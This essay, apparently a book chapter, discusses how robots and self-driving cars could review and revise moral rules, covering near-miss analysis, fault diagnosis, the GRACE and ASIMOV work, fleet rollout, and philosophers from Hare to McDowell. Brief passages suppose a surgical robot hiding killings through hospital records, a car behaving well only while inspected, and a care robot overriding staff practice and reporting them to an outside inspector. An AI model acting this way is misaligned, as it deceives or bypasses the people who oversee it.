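Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If the car brakes hard at once, it stops after about 14 metres, a metre short of the child. A review that scored only the result would record a success and not change how fast the car drives. The valence of a near miss therefore has to reflect how close it came to causing harm.

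The car can look for an upstream decision point by replaying the event with small changes. If the child had stepped out 10 metres ahead, the car would have hit the child at about 26 kilometres an hour, but at 40 kilometres an hour it could have stopped in just under 9 metres. The car then works out where it could still have slowed to 40 before reaching the parked vehicles. Gentle braking of 2 metres per second every second takes about 17 metres, so the decision point is about 17 metres before the first parked vehicle, when neither the child nor a ball was visible.

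This search works only if the case covers the seconds before the child appeared, which Kuipers's format allows. He wants the robot to analyse a crisis this way whether it ended well or badly. He also values near misses because they often contain a "third way" out, such as an empty lane beside the car, so the robot can practise on problems that have a solution.

In hindsight, it is too easy to find an earlier choice that would have helped. The car would have avoided the child if it had not made the journey at all. The review therefore has to compare the drawbacks of making each earlier choice every time. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h along a 100-metre row of parked vehicles adds about two seconds. Avoiding every street with parked vehicles would rule out many journeys.

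### Finding the fault

Suppose the car brakes for a ball and a lorry hits the car from behind. The review could reveal any of four faults, each needing a different repair.

| Finding | What the records might show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was wrong | The car brakes much harder for balls than it needs to, and causes collisions in ordinary traffic | Replace the rule |
| The rule lacked an exception | Hard braking works well unless a heavy vehicle is close behind | Add the exception and keep the rest |
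| Perception failed | The rule already had that exception, but dirt on the rear camera hid the lorry | Clean the camera and keep the rule |
| Execution failed | The car chose gentle braking, but a faulty valve applied full force | Mend the brakes and keep the rule |

A review can tell these faults apart by checking the steps in reverse. It first compares the car's command with what the brakes did. If they match, it corrects the description of the scene and applies the rule again. If the rule now gives a better action, perception was at fault. If it gives the same bad action, the rule needs revision, and other stored cases can show whether it fails generally or only in one kind of situation. Sometimes the review will find no fault, because a sensible action can end badly, and it should then confirm the rule.

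A wrong diagnosis can do harm. If the review attributes a mistake to the rule when the cause was a dirty camera, the car may learn to brake gently for every ball. That would make children less safe and leave the camera dirty.

An event can also have more than one fault. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had misclassified the collision as a side impact, a failure of perception. But a rule requiring the car to locate the person before moving again would have prevented the dragging despite that error.

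Some designs make a robot more cautious after it causes harm, without diagnosing the cause. Arkin and colleagues describe an "ethical adaptor" from Arkin's earlier work, which uses a mathematical model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour so that the same harm becomes less likely. The adaptor has run in simulation. It is a reasonable stopgap, but people still need to look for the cause.

### Explanations as feedback

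Others can help the robot find faults. When it explains an action, it reveals how it described the situation and which rule it applied, so a listener can point out which part was wrong. Kuipers thinks that even being asked for an explanation can help, because an agent that has to justify a poor decision may notice the mistake itself.

Sermanet and colleagues tried prompting their models to give a reason, a safer alternative and the number of the rule they had relied on. This makes errors easier to trace. In the banana example, the rule about fragile items was sensible but was wrongly applied to a banana. Someone who saw only the refusal might have deleted the rule.

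Two related designs turn the listener's reply into a fixed procedure for changing rules. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot might knock people off the bridge, and people who fall into the water drown unless it rescues them. Each rule links a fact to a duty. For example, if a person is in the water, the robot must attempt a rescue. When two duties conflict, a ranking determines which rule the robot follows.

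An adviser, whom Dargasz calls the moral judge, watches the robot. If the robot neglects a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact that gave rise to it. The robot adds a rule linking the two, unless it already has one. It then ranks this rule above the rules it had just been following and works out what else follows from the new ranking. For instance, if the new rule outranks a second rule, it also outranks every rule below that one.

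In one of Dargasz's examples, somebody is drowning, and a person on the bridge is blocking the shortest way to reach them. The robot has one rule in favour of rescue and another against pushing people off the bridge, but no ranking between them. No next step satisfies both rules, so the robot chooses at random and doesn't push the person. The judge objects that somebody was in the water. The robot then ranks rescue first, and from then on it will push people off the bridge whenever the two rules conflict.

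Dargasz considers such a decision arguably justified, but many people would disagree, and the person pushed may drown too. Another problem is that the judge commented on one event, but the new ranking applies to every later conflict between the two rules, even if there are five people on the bridge. A single correction sets the ranking until the judge gives another, whereas in the vote among cases a new case could be outvoted by the old ones.

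A new rule also gives the robot a duty without the skill to carry it out. In this design, a separate neural network has to learn to perform rescues. Prohibitions are easier to add, because a moral version of a shield can remove the actions that would break them.

Dargasz reports that the prototype learned from feedback to reason about its duties and act on them, but that the experiments also revealed limitations. The judge was a program with fixed rules, which gives more consistent advice than a group of people might. If one person ranked rescue first and another ranked the people on the bridge first, the update would place each rule above the other, so the robot also needs a way to keep its ranking coherent.

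### GRACE and the therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to almost any AI agent. In GRACE, a moral module uses rules and rankings to work out which kinds of action are permitted. The original agent chooses an action within those limits, and a guard blocks any action outside them. The adviser, who can be a person, a committee or some other authority, reports the action taken, the kind of action expected and the reason for expecting it.

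The moral module in GRACE can also identify the source of an error by checking which kinds of action it had permitted. Either its own rules produced the error, or the agent broke them and the guard failed to stop it. The module revises its rules in the first case and informs the agent or the guard in the second.

This separates faulty rules from faulty execution but does not treat faulty perception as a separate case. If the module already has the right rule and ranking but failed to detect the fact that should have triggered the rule, adding the rule again changes nothing. Jahn and colleagues also note that the adviser usually sees different information from the agent. The adviser could therefore blame the rules when the agent failed to respond to something it could not have detected.

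Their main example is an imaginary therapy assistant, which they offer as an illustration, not a recommendation. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the privacy rule matches, because the message reveals a location, so the assistant does nothing. The adviser replies that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module then adds a rule for reporting foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

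In a second message, the patient gives the same plan but asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about wishes now applies too, and nobody has ranked it against the rule about reporting. GRACE therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to leave the patient alone. In the example, the assistant reports the danger because reporting better suits its purpose as a therapist. A different agent could do nothing without breaking any rule, and the adviser could only correct it afterwards.

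The ranking can also be too broad. The new rule goes above every rule that matched in the criticised case, including any that had nothing to do with the mistake. If one of those rules later conflicts with the new rule in a different situation, the new rule will already take priority, even though nobody has considered that conflict.

Jahn and colleagues mentioned two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but were still building the full system. They planned to later measure how reliable it is, how much it reduces the agent's performance, and how well it can learn from real human overseers.

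### Amending rules with imagined cases

An adviser who reviews only what a system has already done will discover the gap about the patient's wishes after it has affected a patient. Sermanet and colleagues look for gaps in advance. Their method, auto-amending, has a language model describe a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and write an amendment for that situation. The model repeats these steps until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery. An amendment that tells the robot to minimise harm would allow the operation.

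They applied the method to several of the rule lists, or constitutions, that they tested on their ASIMOV benchmark. The table shows one list of 32 rules, which a model generated from pictures. The scores are the percentage of answers that agreed with human judgements, first in the normal test and then in a test whose prompt reversed good and bad.

| Rounds of amendment | Normal test | Reversed test | Average | Length in characters |
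|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% | 2,990 |
| 1 | 84.4% | 69.5% | 76.9% | 5,813 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 72.1% | 77.9% | 9,852 |
| 5 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 33,776 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% | 66,803 |

Over five rounds, the average score rose from 68.7% to 80.6%. More than two-thirds of that gain came in the first round, and most of it came from the reversed test. In the normal test, which is closer to ordinary use, the score rose by 7.6 points. With the original rules, the model scored slightly below the 83.6% it had reached with no constitution and a vaguer question. After five rounds of amendment, it scored about three points above that. The last five rounds doubled the length of the text but added less than one point on average.

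Amending a constitution can also make it worse. The average score for Asimov's Three Laws fell from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and to 67.7% after ten. Sermanet and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that phrases such as "minimise harm" leave more to the model's judgement, which is dangerous when a prompt has reversed that judgement. A longer list of 128 rules fell from 74.5% to 72.5% after one round but reached 80.5% after five, so a designer who checked only the first round would have abandoned a useful revision.

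The method finds only problems that a language model can generate. No robot acts on the amended rules, so the process gets no feedback from the results, and the scores measure agreement with people's answers rather than prevention of harm. The amended rules also tend to become more general and more alike. Sermanet and colleagues think future versions should examine the whole constitution to find conflicts between rules and shorten it.

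### Testing a revision before using it

The fall in the scores for Asimov's laws shows why a revised rule needs a test. A robot can start by applying the revised rule to its own old cases. Suppose the review proposes that a car brake gently for a ball whenever a heavy vehicle is less than 10 metres behind. The car has 200 old cases involving balls, and the revised rule gives the same action in 188 of them. In the other 12, the car braked hard, and the records don't show what gentle braking would have done. If a child was present in two of those 12, somebody has to simulate those two to find out whether the car would still have stopped in time.

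Some cases should play no part in writing or choosing the revision, because a revision chosen after repeated testing on the same cases may have scored well by luck. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on their benchmark, and the highest score is probably partly due to chance.

They also say that people should have the final say and carefully review any constitution before a robot uses it. The 32-rule list was still readable after five rounds, at roughly 5,500 words. Their highest-scoring constitution is nearly nine times as long, and few people would notice one bad amendment in it. Reviewers would do better with a short list of the changes and the past decisions they would alter. In Dargasz's procedure, by contrast, a correction changes the ranking as soon as the judge gives it, so the judge would have to foresee its other effects unaided.

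### Copying a revision to other robots

A strong argument for sharing experience between cars is that a fleet can learn about dangers that a single car meets too rarely to learn much about. If a child follows one ball in a thousand and a car meets ten balls a year, the car will meet such a child about once a century. A fleet of 10,000 cars will meet about 100 of them every year.

The same numbers make a bad revision more dangerous. If a rule passes 1,000 representative cases without a serious failure, that shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times in a thousand. In a fleet that meets 100,000 balls a year, that could mean up to about 300 serious failures.

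Kuipers asks what limits there are on copying expertise from one robot to another. Some come from differences between the machines. A rule that a small car learned about when to brake may be useless to a loaded van that needs twice the distance to stop. A robot whose software has no category for places where a child could hide can't apply a rule about them.

The right rule can also depend on the workplace. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a factory may want its robots to freeze when people are near, while a hospital may need them to keep working. One of their generated rules barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would severely limit most robots but might suit some health-care settings.

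It is therefore safer to share cases across the whole fleet but introduce revised rules gradually. Engineers could first run the revised rule in a few cars while the old rule stays in control, and record where the two disagree. If the revised rule's choices look sensible in those cases, a small group of cars could start to act on them. The engineers should keep the old version so that they can restore it quickly. Kuipers expects people to judge a whole fleet by the conduct of each car, but after a revision, some of the conduct they have seen will reflect a rule that the cars no longer use.

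Someone might also alter the rules while they are being sent to the robots. Sermanet and colleagues suggest computing a short code from the approved text and regularly checking each robot's copy against official versions on trusted servers. This would expose an altered copy but not a mistake in the approved text, because copies containing the mistake would still match the official version.

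## By what standard a rule is judged

Engineers can check that every robot in a fleet has the approved rules, but somebody first has to decide that those rules deserve approval. Slow review also needs a measure of success to mark a case as good or bad, and the same event can be good by one reasonable measure and bad by another.

### The welfare of society

In 2016 Kuipers called his position "a kind of rule utilitarianism". On this view, people should choose the rules that have the best overall effects and then judge actions by those rules. For example, stealing is wrong even when the thief gains, because everyone is worse off when people can't count on keeping their property and must keep paying to protect it. The robot's rules, cases and small calculations are practical approximations to that overall good.

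In one 2016 paper, Kuipers asked whether a moral rule improves outcomes for all members of society. In his lecture abstract, he made the ultimate test whether the society survives, thrives and produces viable successors, and he treated the welfare of individuals as secondary "in an evolutionary sense". These tests can give different results. If a rule let a city's cars drive faster through one poor district, everyone else's journeys would be shorter, but a few more children there would be injured. The city might thrive, but the rule would not improve outcomes for all its members.

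Neither test includes a way to measure the result. Kuipers listed the evaluation of moral rules as an open problem. Researchers had used simulated evolution to find out which strategies are stable in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but he had no equivalent method for the rules of a real society. Stability alone would not be enough, because mutual betrayal is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma and bad for both players.

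### Hare's two levels

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a fuller account of how slow reasoning can judge quick rules. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) distinguishes intuitive moral thinking, which applies simple principles people have already learned, from critical moral thinking, which selects those principles and decides between them when they conflict. This resembles Greene's division between quick and slow judgement, but Hare was describing how people ought to think, so experiments on how they do think cannot refute his account.

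Hare gave several reasons why people need the intuitive level. They cannot learn principles beyond a certain complexity. New situations never match old ones exactly, so a useful principle has to leave out most of the details. People under stress have no time for long reasoning, and they easily "cook" it in their own favour, for instance by convincing themselves that a convenient lie does a lot of good and hardly any harm. Hare compared a person without such principles to a driver who has forgotten how to drive and must work out at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

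The intuitive level is not enough on its own, because its simple principles conflict and sometimes do not suit a new situation. Hare thought it circular to settle such conflicts by intuition, since the upbringing that produced the intuitions may have been flawed.

Critical thinking starts from the logical requirement that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one situation must make the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which they are somebody else. A designer who says that a car should brake hard for a ball with a lorry close behind must also accept that judgement when imagining themselves as the child, as the passenger and as the lorry driver. Hare argued that people can accept only a judgement that does the best overall for everyone involved. Critical thinking therefore leads to the same answers as act utilitarianism, which judges each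 action by its own consequences.

Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge, instant reasoning and no selfish bias, who would need only critical thinking. At the other extreme is the "prole", a name from George Orwell's *1984*, who cannot think critically at all and has to get principles from other people. Everyone else is somewhere in between. In Hare's view, the best set of principles is the one that leads people to act most nearly as the archangel would. A robot may come closer than a person to the archangel's speed, but it can still lack facts the archangel would know, such as whether a child is behind a parked car.

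Slow review should therefore estimate how often a rule helps or harms and by how much, without giving extra weight to striking exceptions. Hare's example is the rule to wear a seat belt. A belt can kill an unconscious driver who would otherwise have been thrown clear of a burning car. But if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one. The rule would still fail if the average harm in the 5% were more than 19 times the average benefit in the 95%.

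### Dennett on ending the argument

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed that people have too little time to calculate, but he doubted that anyone had done the calculations in advance. *The Moral First Aid Manual* (Dennett, 1986) begins with John Stuart Mill's defence of utilitarianism. Mill had pointed out that sailors look up the positions of the stars in the *Nautical Almanac*, which astronomers have calculated in advance, and that people likewise go through life with their minds made up on common moral questions.

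Dennett replied that nobody has produced a moral equivalent of the nautical almanac, because no ethical theory is as widely accepted as astronomy and none supplies a procedure that people can carry out. He said people guessed at their everyday moral rules rather than deriving them from a theory. He compared them to weather forecasters whose perfect method takes a month to predict tomorrow's weather, so they look at the maps and apply their favourite sayings instead.

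Dennett's main example is a philosophy department that must award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 applications. Reading them all would stop the department's teaching and use up the prize money. Colleagues he asked tended to suggest a crude first cut, such as average grades, then a lottery, then a careful reading of perhaps 50 or 100 files. This will probably miss the best candidate, and afterwards anyone can think of a better method. Dennett thought all decisions under time pressure are like this. Herbert Simon, who first analysed the pattern, called it *satisficing*.

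A single person also thinks of reasons faster than they can weigh them. Dennett concluded that people need "conversation-stoppers", considerations that end deliberation, such as "But that would be murder" or "But that would be to break a promise". A clever critic can challenge any of them, and none always gives the best result. He defended them because they work somewhat, while having no rules does not work at all.

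An agent must also keep to the rule when doubts arise. Dennett borrowed a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems obviously right until you wonder whether somebody else is having doubts. If each of the other nineteen has a 12% chance of pushing, holding back pays only about $88 on average, so the doubt becomes a reason to push, whereas people who never started to wonder would each get $1,000.

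When the timer in the LIDA model runs out, the model carries out whichever proposal remains. A conversation-stopper such as "But that would be murder" is safer because it ends the argument in favour of not killing.

However, Dennett did not want any rule to be permanently exempt from criticism. A later reply, *For and Against Moral Conversation-Stoppers* (2018), accepts that conversation-stoppers are useful in practice but recommends being habitually suspicious of them.

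 A robot can do both more easily than a person can, by obeying the rule while it acts and questioning it during review.

Hare and Dennett disagree about what such a review can achieve. Hare thought that critical thinking aims at a right answer, which good rules approximate. Dennett assumed that we will never reach a final answer. If he is right, a review can still show that one braking rule is better than another, but not how far either is from the ideal.

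### Rule worship

Both philosophers let an agent follow a rule that sometimes gives a worse result. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, thought this made no sense. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) attacked the view that people should test actions only by rules, and test only the rules by their consequences. He objected that if the purpose of a rule is to do good, keeping it when breaking it would do more good defeats that purpose. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, his 1973 book with Bernard Williams, he also accused some duty-based ethics of "superstitious 'rule worship'", because its principles must sometimes lead to avoidable misery.

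The usual reply is that an agent seldom knows when it has met a real exception. Suppose a care robot must get a supervisor's approval before giving any drug, and that breaking this rule would be better in 50 of every 1,000 requests. The robot can tell exceptions from ordinary requests with 90% accuracy. It will identify 45 of the 50 exceptions, but it will also mistake 95 of the 950 ordinary requests for exceptions. So when it judges a request to be an exception, it is right only 45 times in 140, or about 32% of the time. It should keep the rule unless breaking it in a real exception does more than about twice as much good as breaking it in an ordinary request does harm.

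At 99% accuracy, the robot would find about 50 real exceptions and only about 10 false ones. Smart's charge would then be much harder to answer, and the designer should write the exception into the rule. The reply justifies keeping a rule unchanged only until a review finds a reliable way for the robot to recognise its exceptions.

### Believing in a rule and using it

Williams thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994) cites the 1985 book and the 1988 essay in which he developed his objections to Hare.

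A nurse may believe that she must never lie to a patient. On Hare's theory, this belief is valuable because nurses who hold it do more good. If she remembers this on the ward, the belief becomes a tool she could put aside. If she has to forget it, her honesty depends on hiding part of her reasoning from herself. Williams denied that a person can divide herself in this way and still hold the principle sincerely.

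Hare thought that people already live with something like this division. He imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage because the police would use her to find out about her father. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies. He is sure he ought to lie, but he feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He refused to call moral principles rules of thumb because an engineer feels no guilt about departing from one.

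The example shows that someone can override a principle and still feel bound by it. It does not fully answer Williams, who was concerned with what the person thinks the principle is for.

A robot that stores its rule as a pattern has no sincere belief to undermine, and its designer can prevent the review from weakening the rule during an action. The harder problem is the trust of the people who rely on the robot. As Dennett reports, Williams held that a society's ethical institutions should not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. If patients believe that a robot will never deceive them, while its designers let the review permit deception whenever the average result is better, the patients' trust depends on a misunderstanding. The designers could publish the conditions under which the rule can change. But if patients would stop trusting the robot after reading them, the arrangement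 fails by Kuipers's own standard, because he values moral rules for the trust they support.

### The surgeon and the five patients

In Kuipers's example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy, sedated man for his organs. A duty-based philosopher says this is wrong whatever the results, because it uses a person merely as a means.

In 2016 Kuipers defended the same verdict by its consequences, arguing that fear of such killings would keep other people away from life-saving examinations. This defence works only if the public is likely enough to find out. Suppose that discovery would cause 1,000 further deaths. The killing saves four lives on balance, so it lowers expected deaths whenever the chance of discovery is below 0.4%. A surgical robot that also controlled the hospital's records might be able to keep the chance that low. Kuipers's reason for sparing the sedated man would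 then no longer apply, although the killing would harm him just as much.

Hare discussed a similar case, in which a sheriff hangs an innocent man and knows that nobody will learn the truth. He was not surprised that people find this repugnant, because their intuitions suit ordinary cases, and he thought it good that they have them. He would choose a surgeon's principles by what happens when real surgeons adopt them, and some surgeons who killed in secret would be wrong to think nobody would find out. This is a strong argument against giving the robot an exception for secret killings. But Hare must still accept that the killing would be right if the facts really were as the example describes, and the duty-based philosopher denies this.

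Opponents of utilitarianism can think that results sometimes matter. Hare pointed out that Williams seemed at least to consider that shooting might be right in his own example, where shooting one innocent man would save nineteen others.

Kuipers gave another answer in his lecture abstract, where he wrote that a good surgeon "keeps faith with the patient". This is much closer to what the duty-based philosopher wants, because it doesn't mention the number of lives or the chance of discovery. But in the same abstract he treats virtues and duties as approximations to the welfare of society, so keeping faith would still ultimately matter because of its results.

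For a robot, the dispute determines whether slow review may change the rule. Enough new results could overturn the prohibition on killing patients if it summarises past results, but not if it holds regardless of results. A designer who is unsure which view is right still has a good reason to prevent the robot from revising this prohibition, because one bad estimate of the chance that a killing would be discovered could lead it to kill. The reason-based delivery robot had no such protection and would push people off a bridge after a single correction.

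### Good results and good decisions

Most rules need to change with the evidence, and actual results are the most obvious kind. But results can mislead through *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the agent could have known.

Suppose a care robot lifts patients out of bed without checking the strap on the sling. Skipping the check saves a minute, worth 1 unit. In 1% of these lifts the strap slips and the patient breaks a hip, which counts as 1,000 units of harm. The expected value of skipping the check is 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9, so it is a bad decision every time. But the chance of 50 lifts without an accident is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A review based only on results would then approve skipping the check, because all 50 cases turned out well. It could also condemn a robot that checked the strap carefully but had an accident because of a hidden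 flaw in the buckle.

The four standards apply to one of those lucky lifts as follows.

| Standard | What the review considers | Verdict on a safe lift without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results | What happened afterwards | Good, because the patient is unhurt and the robot saved a minute |
| Expected results | What was likely, given what the robot could have known | Bad, because the risk outweighs the minute |
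| Coherence | Whether the action fits the robot's other duties | Bad, if the robot must already check a wheelchair's brakes for the same reason |
| Social agreement | What people accept | Uncertain, because hurried staff may approve and patients may object |

Hare similarly distinguished what is right from what is rational. Roughly, the right action is the one the archangel would choose, and the rational action is the one most likely to be right. Skipping the check is never rational, even when it turns out well.

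Expected results depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. If the robot wrongly estimated that the strap would slip once in a million lifts, its decision would look sensible by its own figures. The review should therefore use the risk that the robot could reasonably have known, and correct it from the records of many lifts. Kuipers raised a similar doubt about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. In the story, his body is certain to stop it, but a real bystander would have to guess. With five people on the track, pushing him leads to more expected deaths than doing nothing if the chance of success is below one in five.

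Even actual results do not always show whether a rule was good. Dennett thought nobody could yet say whether the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a good or bad thing to have happened. It might have prevented worse accidents by frightening people into greater care, or done harm by turning them towards dirtier fuels. A chess program can trace the value of a move back from checkmate, but life has no such final result. A robot's designers therefore have to choose how long to keep counting an action's consequences. A few minutes may be enough for a braking decision, whereas a patient might discover a robot's comforting lie months later.

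### Coherence with other duties

A review can check whether a rule is coherent with the robot's other principles before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a proposed rule lets a robot give patients medicine they have refused by hiding it in their food. The rule conflicts with the robot's duty to get consent, so the review can reject it. The general method, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, involves adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

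Hare distrusted the appeal to moral intuitions because its defenders gave no clear account of how to weigh one intuition against another. He thought that people could always find a prejudice to support the answer they wanted, as long as their audience shared it. A coherent set of rules can also be wrong throughout. If a robot has learned to put the convenience of staff before the comfort of patients in every part of its work, a new rule that does the same will fit with the rest.

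Coherence has some use despite Hare's criticism, because a conflict between rules shows that at least one of them needs attention. Identifying which one requires something other than coherence.

### Matching the standard to the rule

Social agreement is the right standard for conventions. Driving on the right is no better in itself than driving on the left, and it is safe because everyone does it. A robot that reviewed the rule on its own and changed sides would cause a crash. Agreement also matters for courtesy, such as how close to stand to a patient.

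Expected results are the better standard for rules about risk, including "brake for balls" and "check the strap", and actual results are used to correct the estimates. A robot can rely more directly on actual results when mistakes are frequent, minor and quickly visible. For example, it can learn how firmly to hold a cup by noticing how often it spills a drink.

Rules that protect a person from deliberate harm need a stricter standard. Coherence can help define them, but a robot should not remove them just because it has had a run of good results or the people nearby approve. Any change should require a decision by people who are accountable for it.

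### When the consensus is wrong

In 2018, Kuipers expected explanations mainly to spread a society's existing moral beliefs. He also thought that a new view could reach a tipping point, after which the consensus may change "with startling speed". He noted that robots would behave differently in different societies, but treated that subject as beyond the scope of his article.

Slavery, one of his earlier examples of moral change, shows the danger of relying on consensus. If agreement were the only standard, slavery would have been acceptable until opinion changed, and its early opponents would have been wrong. Judging a rule by whether a society survives and thrives is little better, because slave-owning societies could last for centuries. If a rule must improve outcomes for all members, slavery fails only if slaves count as members, which slave owners could deny. Hare's test avoids this problem,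 because a slave owner would have to accept slavery even if he were the slave.

Robots could make a bad consensus harder to change. If thousands of them followed the same accepted rule and justified it the same way, people would encounter the old view every day. But a robot that changed the rule whenever its own review disagreed might abandon a sound consensus because of an error in its data.

Suppose the staff of a care home all agree that its robots should strap confused residents into bed at night so that nobody has to watch them. A robot reviews this practice and finds that the staff would not accept it if they were in the residents' place. The robot could keep watch beside the bed for the time being and report the disagreement, with its reasons, to an inspector outside the home.

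## How concepts of virtue and vice could link perception, goals, plans and actions

Reviewing a robot's conduct one rule or one action at a time can miss a bad pattern, even if every action passes. One way to catch the pattern is with a learned category that applies to patterns of conduct over time, either a *vice concept*, such as reckless, or a *virtue concept*, such as considerate. At the end of his 2018 article, Kuipers called for "mechanisms for learning new concepts for virtues and vices", which would mediate between a robot's perceptions, goals, plans and actions.

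Kuipers discusses the idea in only that one sentence. Elsewhere in the article he describes how people acquire virtues through practice, mentions courteous driving and lets a stored case cover a period of time. But he doesn't name a virtue concept that a robot might learn or explain how one would connect perceptions to goals, plans and actions. A fuller account has to draw on virtue ethics. The considerate and reckless cars in the following examples come from that fuller account, not from Kuipers. So does the idea of using these concepts to find patterns that a review of single actions would miss.

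### Virtue as habit, skill and perception

Aristotle argued in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people acquire moral virtues through habit. People are able by nature to acquire virtues but have to practise them, whereas a stone falls by nature and cannot be trained to rise by throwing it into the air repeatedly. Aristotle also thought that young people could not have practical wisdom, because it requires experience of particular situations. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) apply this to robots and conclude that a machine cannot have practical wisdom until it has learned from realistic data.

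The philosopher Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill. According to a review of her book *Intelligent Virtue*, she defines a virtue as a persistent and reliable disposition to think, feel and behave in certain ways. The learner has to understand why the teacher acts as they do, and has to want to improve. A fast rule such as "brake for balls" is therefore not a virtue if a driver follows it only out of habit. A driver who understands that the rule protects children also slows down beside an ice-cream van.

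Annas (2012) argues in *Practical Expertise* that skilled action is not mere routine, though it can look that way because it is direct and takes little effort. Adams (2015) finds this point important because it explains how somebody can act intelligently without thinking through every step again. A robot that has to act quickly needs the same ability. Kuipers left open whether moral knowledge needs its own kind of learning or whether one method would work for both moral and ordinary skills. If Annas is right, one method might be enough for much of both.

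Critics of comparing virtue to skill object that a skill is only a capacity to act well, while a virtue also requires the right motive. An expert driver who deliberately swerves in front of another car is still an expert, but a person who is deliberately cruel is not kind. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, replies that this difference disappears when we judge the performer as well as the performance. We would hardly admire a driver who could drive well but seldom bothered to, or a self-driving car that drove considerately only while inspectors were watching.

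*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) describes virtue as a way of perceiving. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and noticing this is their whole reason for acting. Suppose you are about to leave for a party and see that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. You know many facts about the evening, including how good the party will be, but if you are kind, your friend's trouble stands out and you stay.

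McDowell adds that a kind person need not have the concept of kindness, and may think of a kind act only as "the thing to do". This exposes a gap in Kuipers's proposal, because having a virtue is different from having a concept of it. A car could learn to drive considerately without any category for considerate driving, while another could label other people's driving with perfect accuracy and still drive badly itself. A virtue concept can link perception to action only if applying it changes what the robot does.

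### Loving good and hating evil

Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, defines virtue and vice as attitudes towards goods and evils, starting with basic ones such as pleasure and pain. Virtue is loving what is good or hating what is evil, and vice is loving what is evil or hating what is good. The definition also applies to virtues and vices themselves. If kindness is good, loving somebody's kindness is a further virtue, and if cruelty is evil, enjoying it is a further vice.

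Few reckless drivers love evil or want to hit anyone. Hurka's article *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001) can still account for them because it separates pure vices, such as malice, from vices of indifference, such as callousness, and vices of disproportion, such as selfishness. A reckless car might show indifference by giving no weight to the chance of a hidden child, or disproportion by counting that danger but giving more weight to saving a few seconds. An engineer would repair the first car by adding the missing concern and the second by changing the concern's weight.

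This can be useful even in a robot without feelings, because its designer can replace love and hatred with goals and weights that influence what the robot looks for and tries to bring about. The result could serve the practical purpose Kuipers had in mind, though many philosophers would deny that it is a virtue.

In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) raise other doubts about Hurka's definition. Somebody has to specify the basic goods and evils before it can be applied, they do not see how to automate it, and they suspect that it is a form of consequentialism. Hurka did intend his account to fit within consequentialism, so it fits well with the view of Kuipers, who values virtues for what they do for society. McDowell instead thinks we learn what right conduct is by understanding how a virtuous person sees things. A designer who follows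 him would start from examples of people who see situations well rather than from a list of goods.

### Four links in one journey

Imagine two cars with the same sensors, brakes and traffic rules. Each is taking a passenger to a station along a street lined with parked vans. An old man is waiting to cross beside a large puddle, and a cyclist is riding ahead towards a bend.

The virtue concept first affects what the car notices. Both cars' cameras record the same street, but the considerate car registers the gaps between the vans as places where a child could be, and also how close the man is to the puddle. The reckless car registers the vans as obstacles and everything between them as clear road.

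McDowell discusses an objection to treating this difference as one of perception, which is that seeing only reveals how the world is, and a person also needs a desire before they will act. A typical robot seems to support the objection. Engineers build its perception software separately from its goals, so it could describe every gap perfectly and still have no goal that would make it act. But a robot's goals can also affect what it sees, because it can't examine everything in equal detail. If a car's designers tell it to spend its limited computing time on whatever might delay the passenger, it will inspect traffic lights closely and doorways hardly at all.

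The two cars then set themselves different goals. When the considerate car notices the gaps, it aims to be able to stop before it reaches each one. It also aims to keep the man dry, though nobody in the car asked it to. The reckless car only tries to reach the station on time.

Simply adding considerate goals can go wrong. Suppose the considerate car stops to let in every driver waiting in a side road. The people behind it, who have the right of way, may wait for minutes. McDowell thinks cases like this show that no virtue works alone. Someone who always spares the feelings of whoever is in front of them will sometimes ignore another person's rights, so real kindness requires the same sensitivity to rights as fairness. A designer therefore can't train "considerate" first and add "fair" in a later update.

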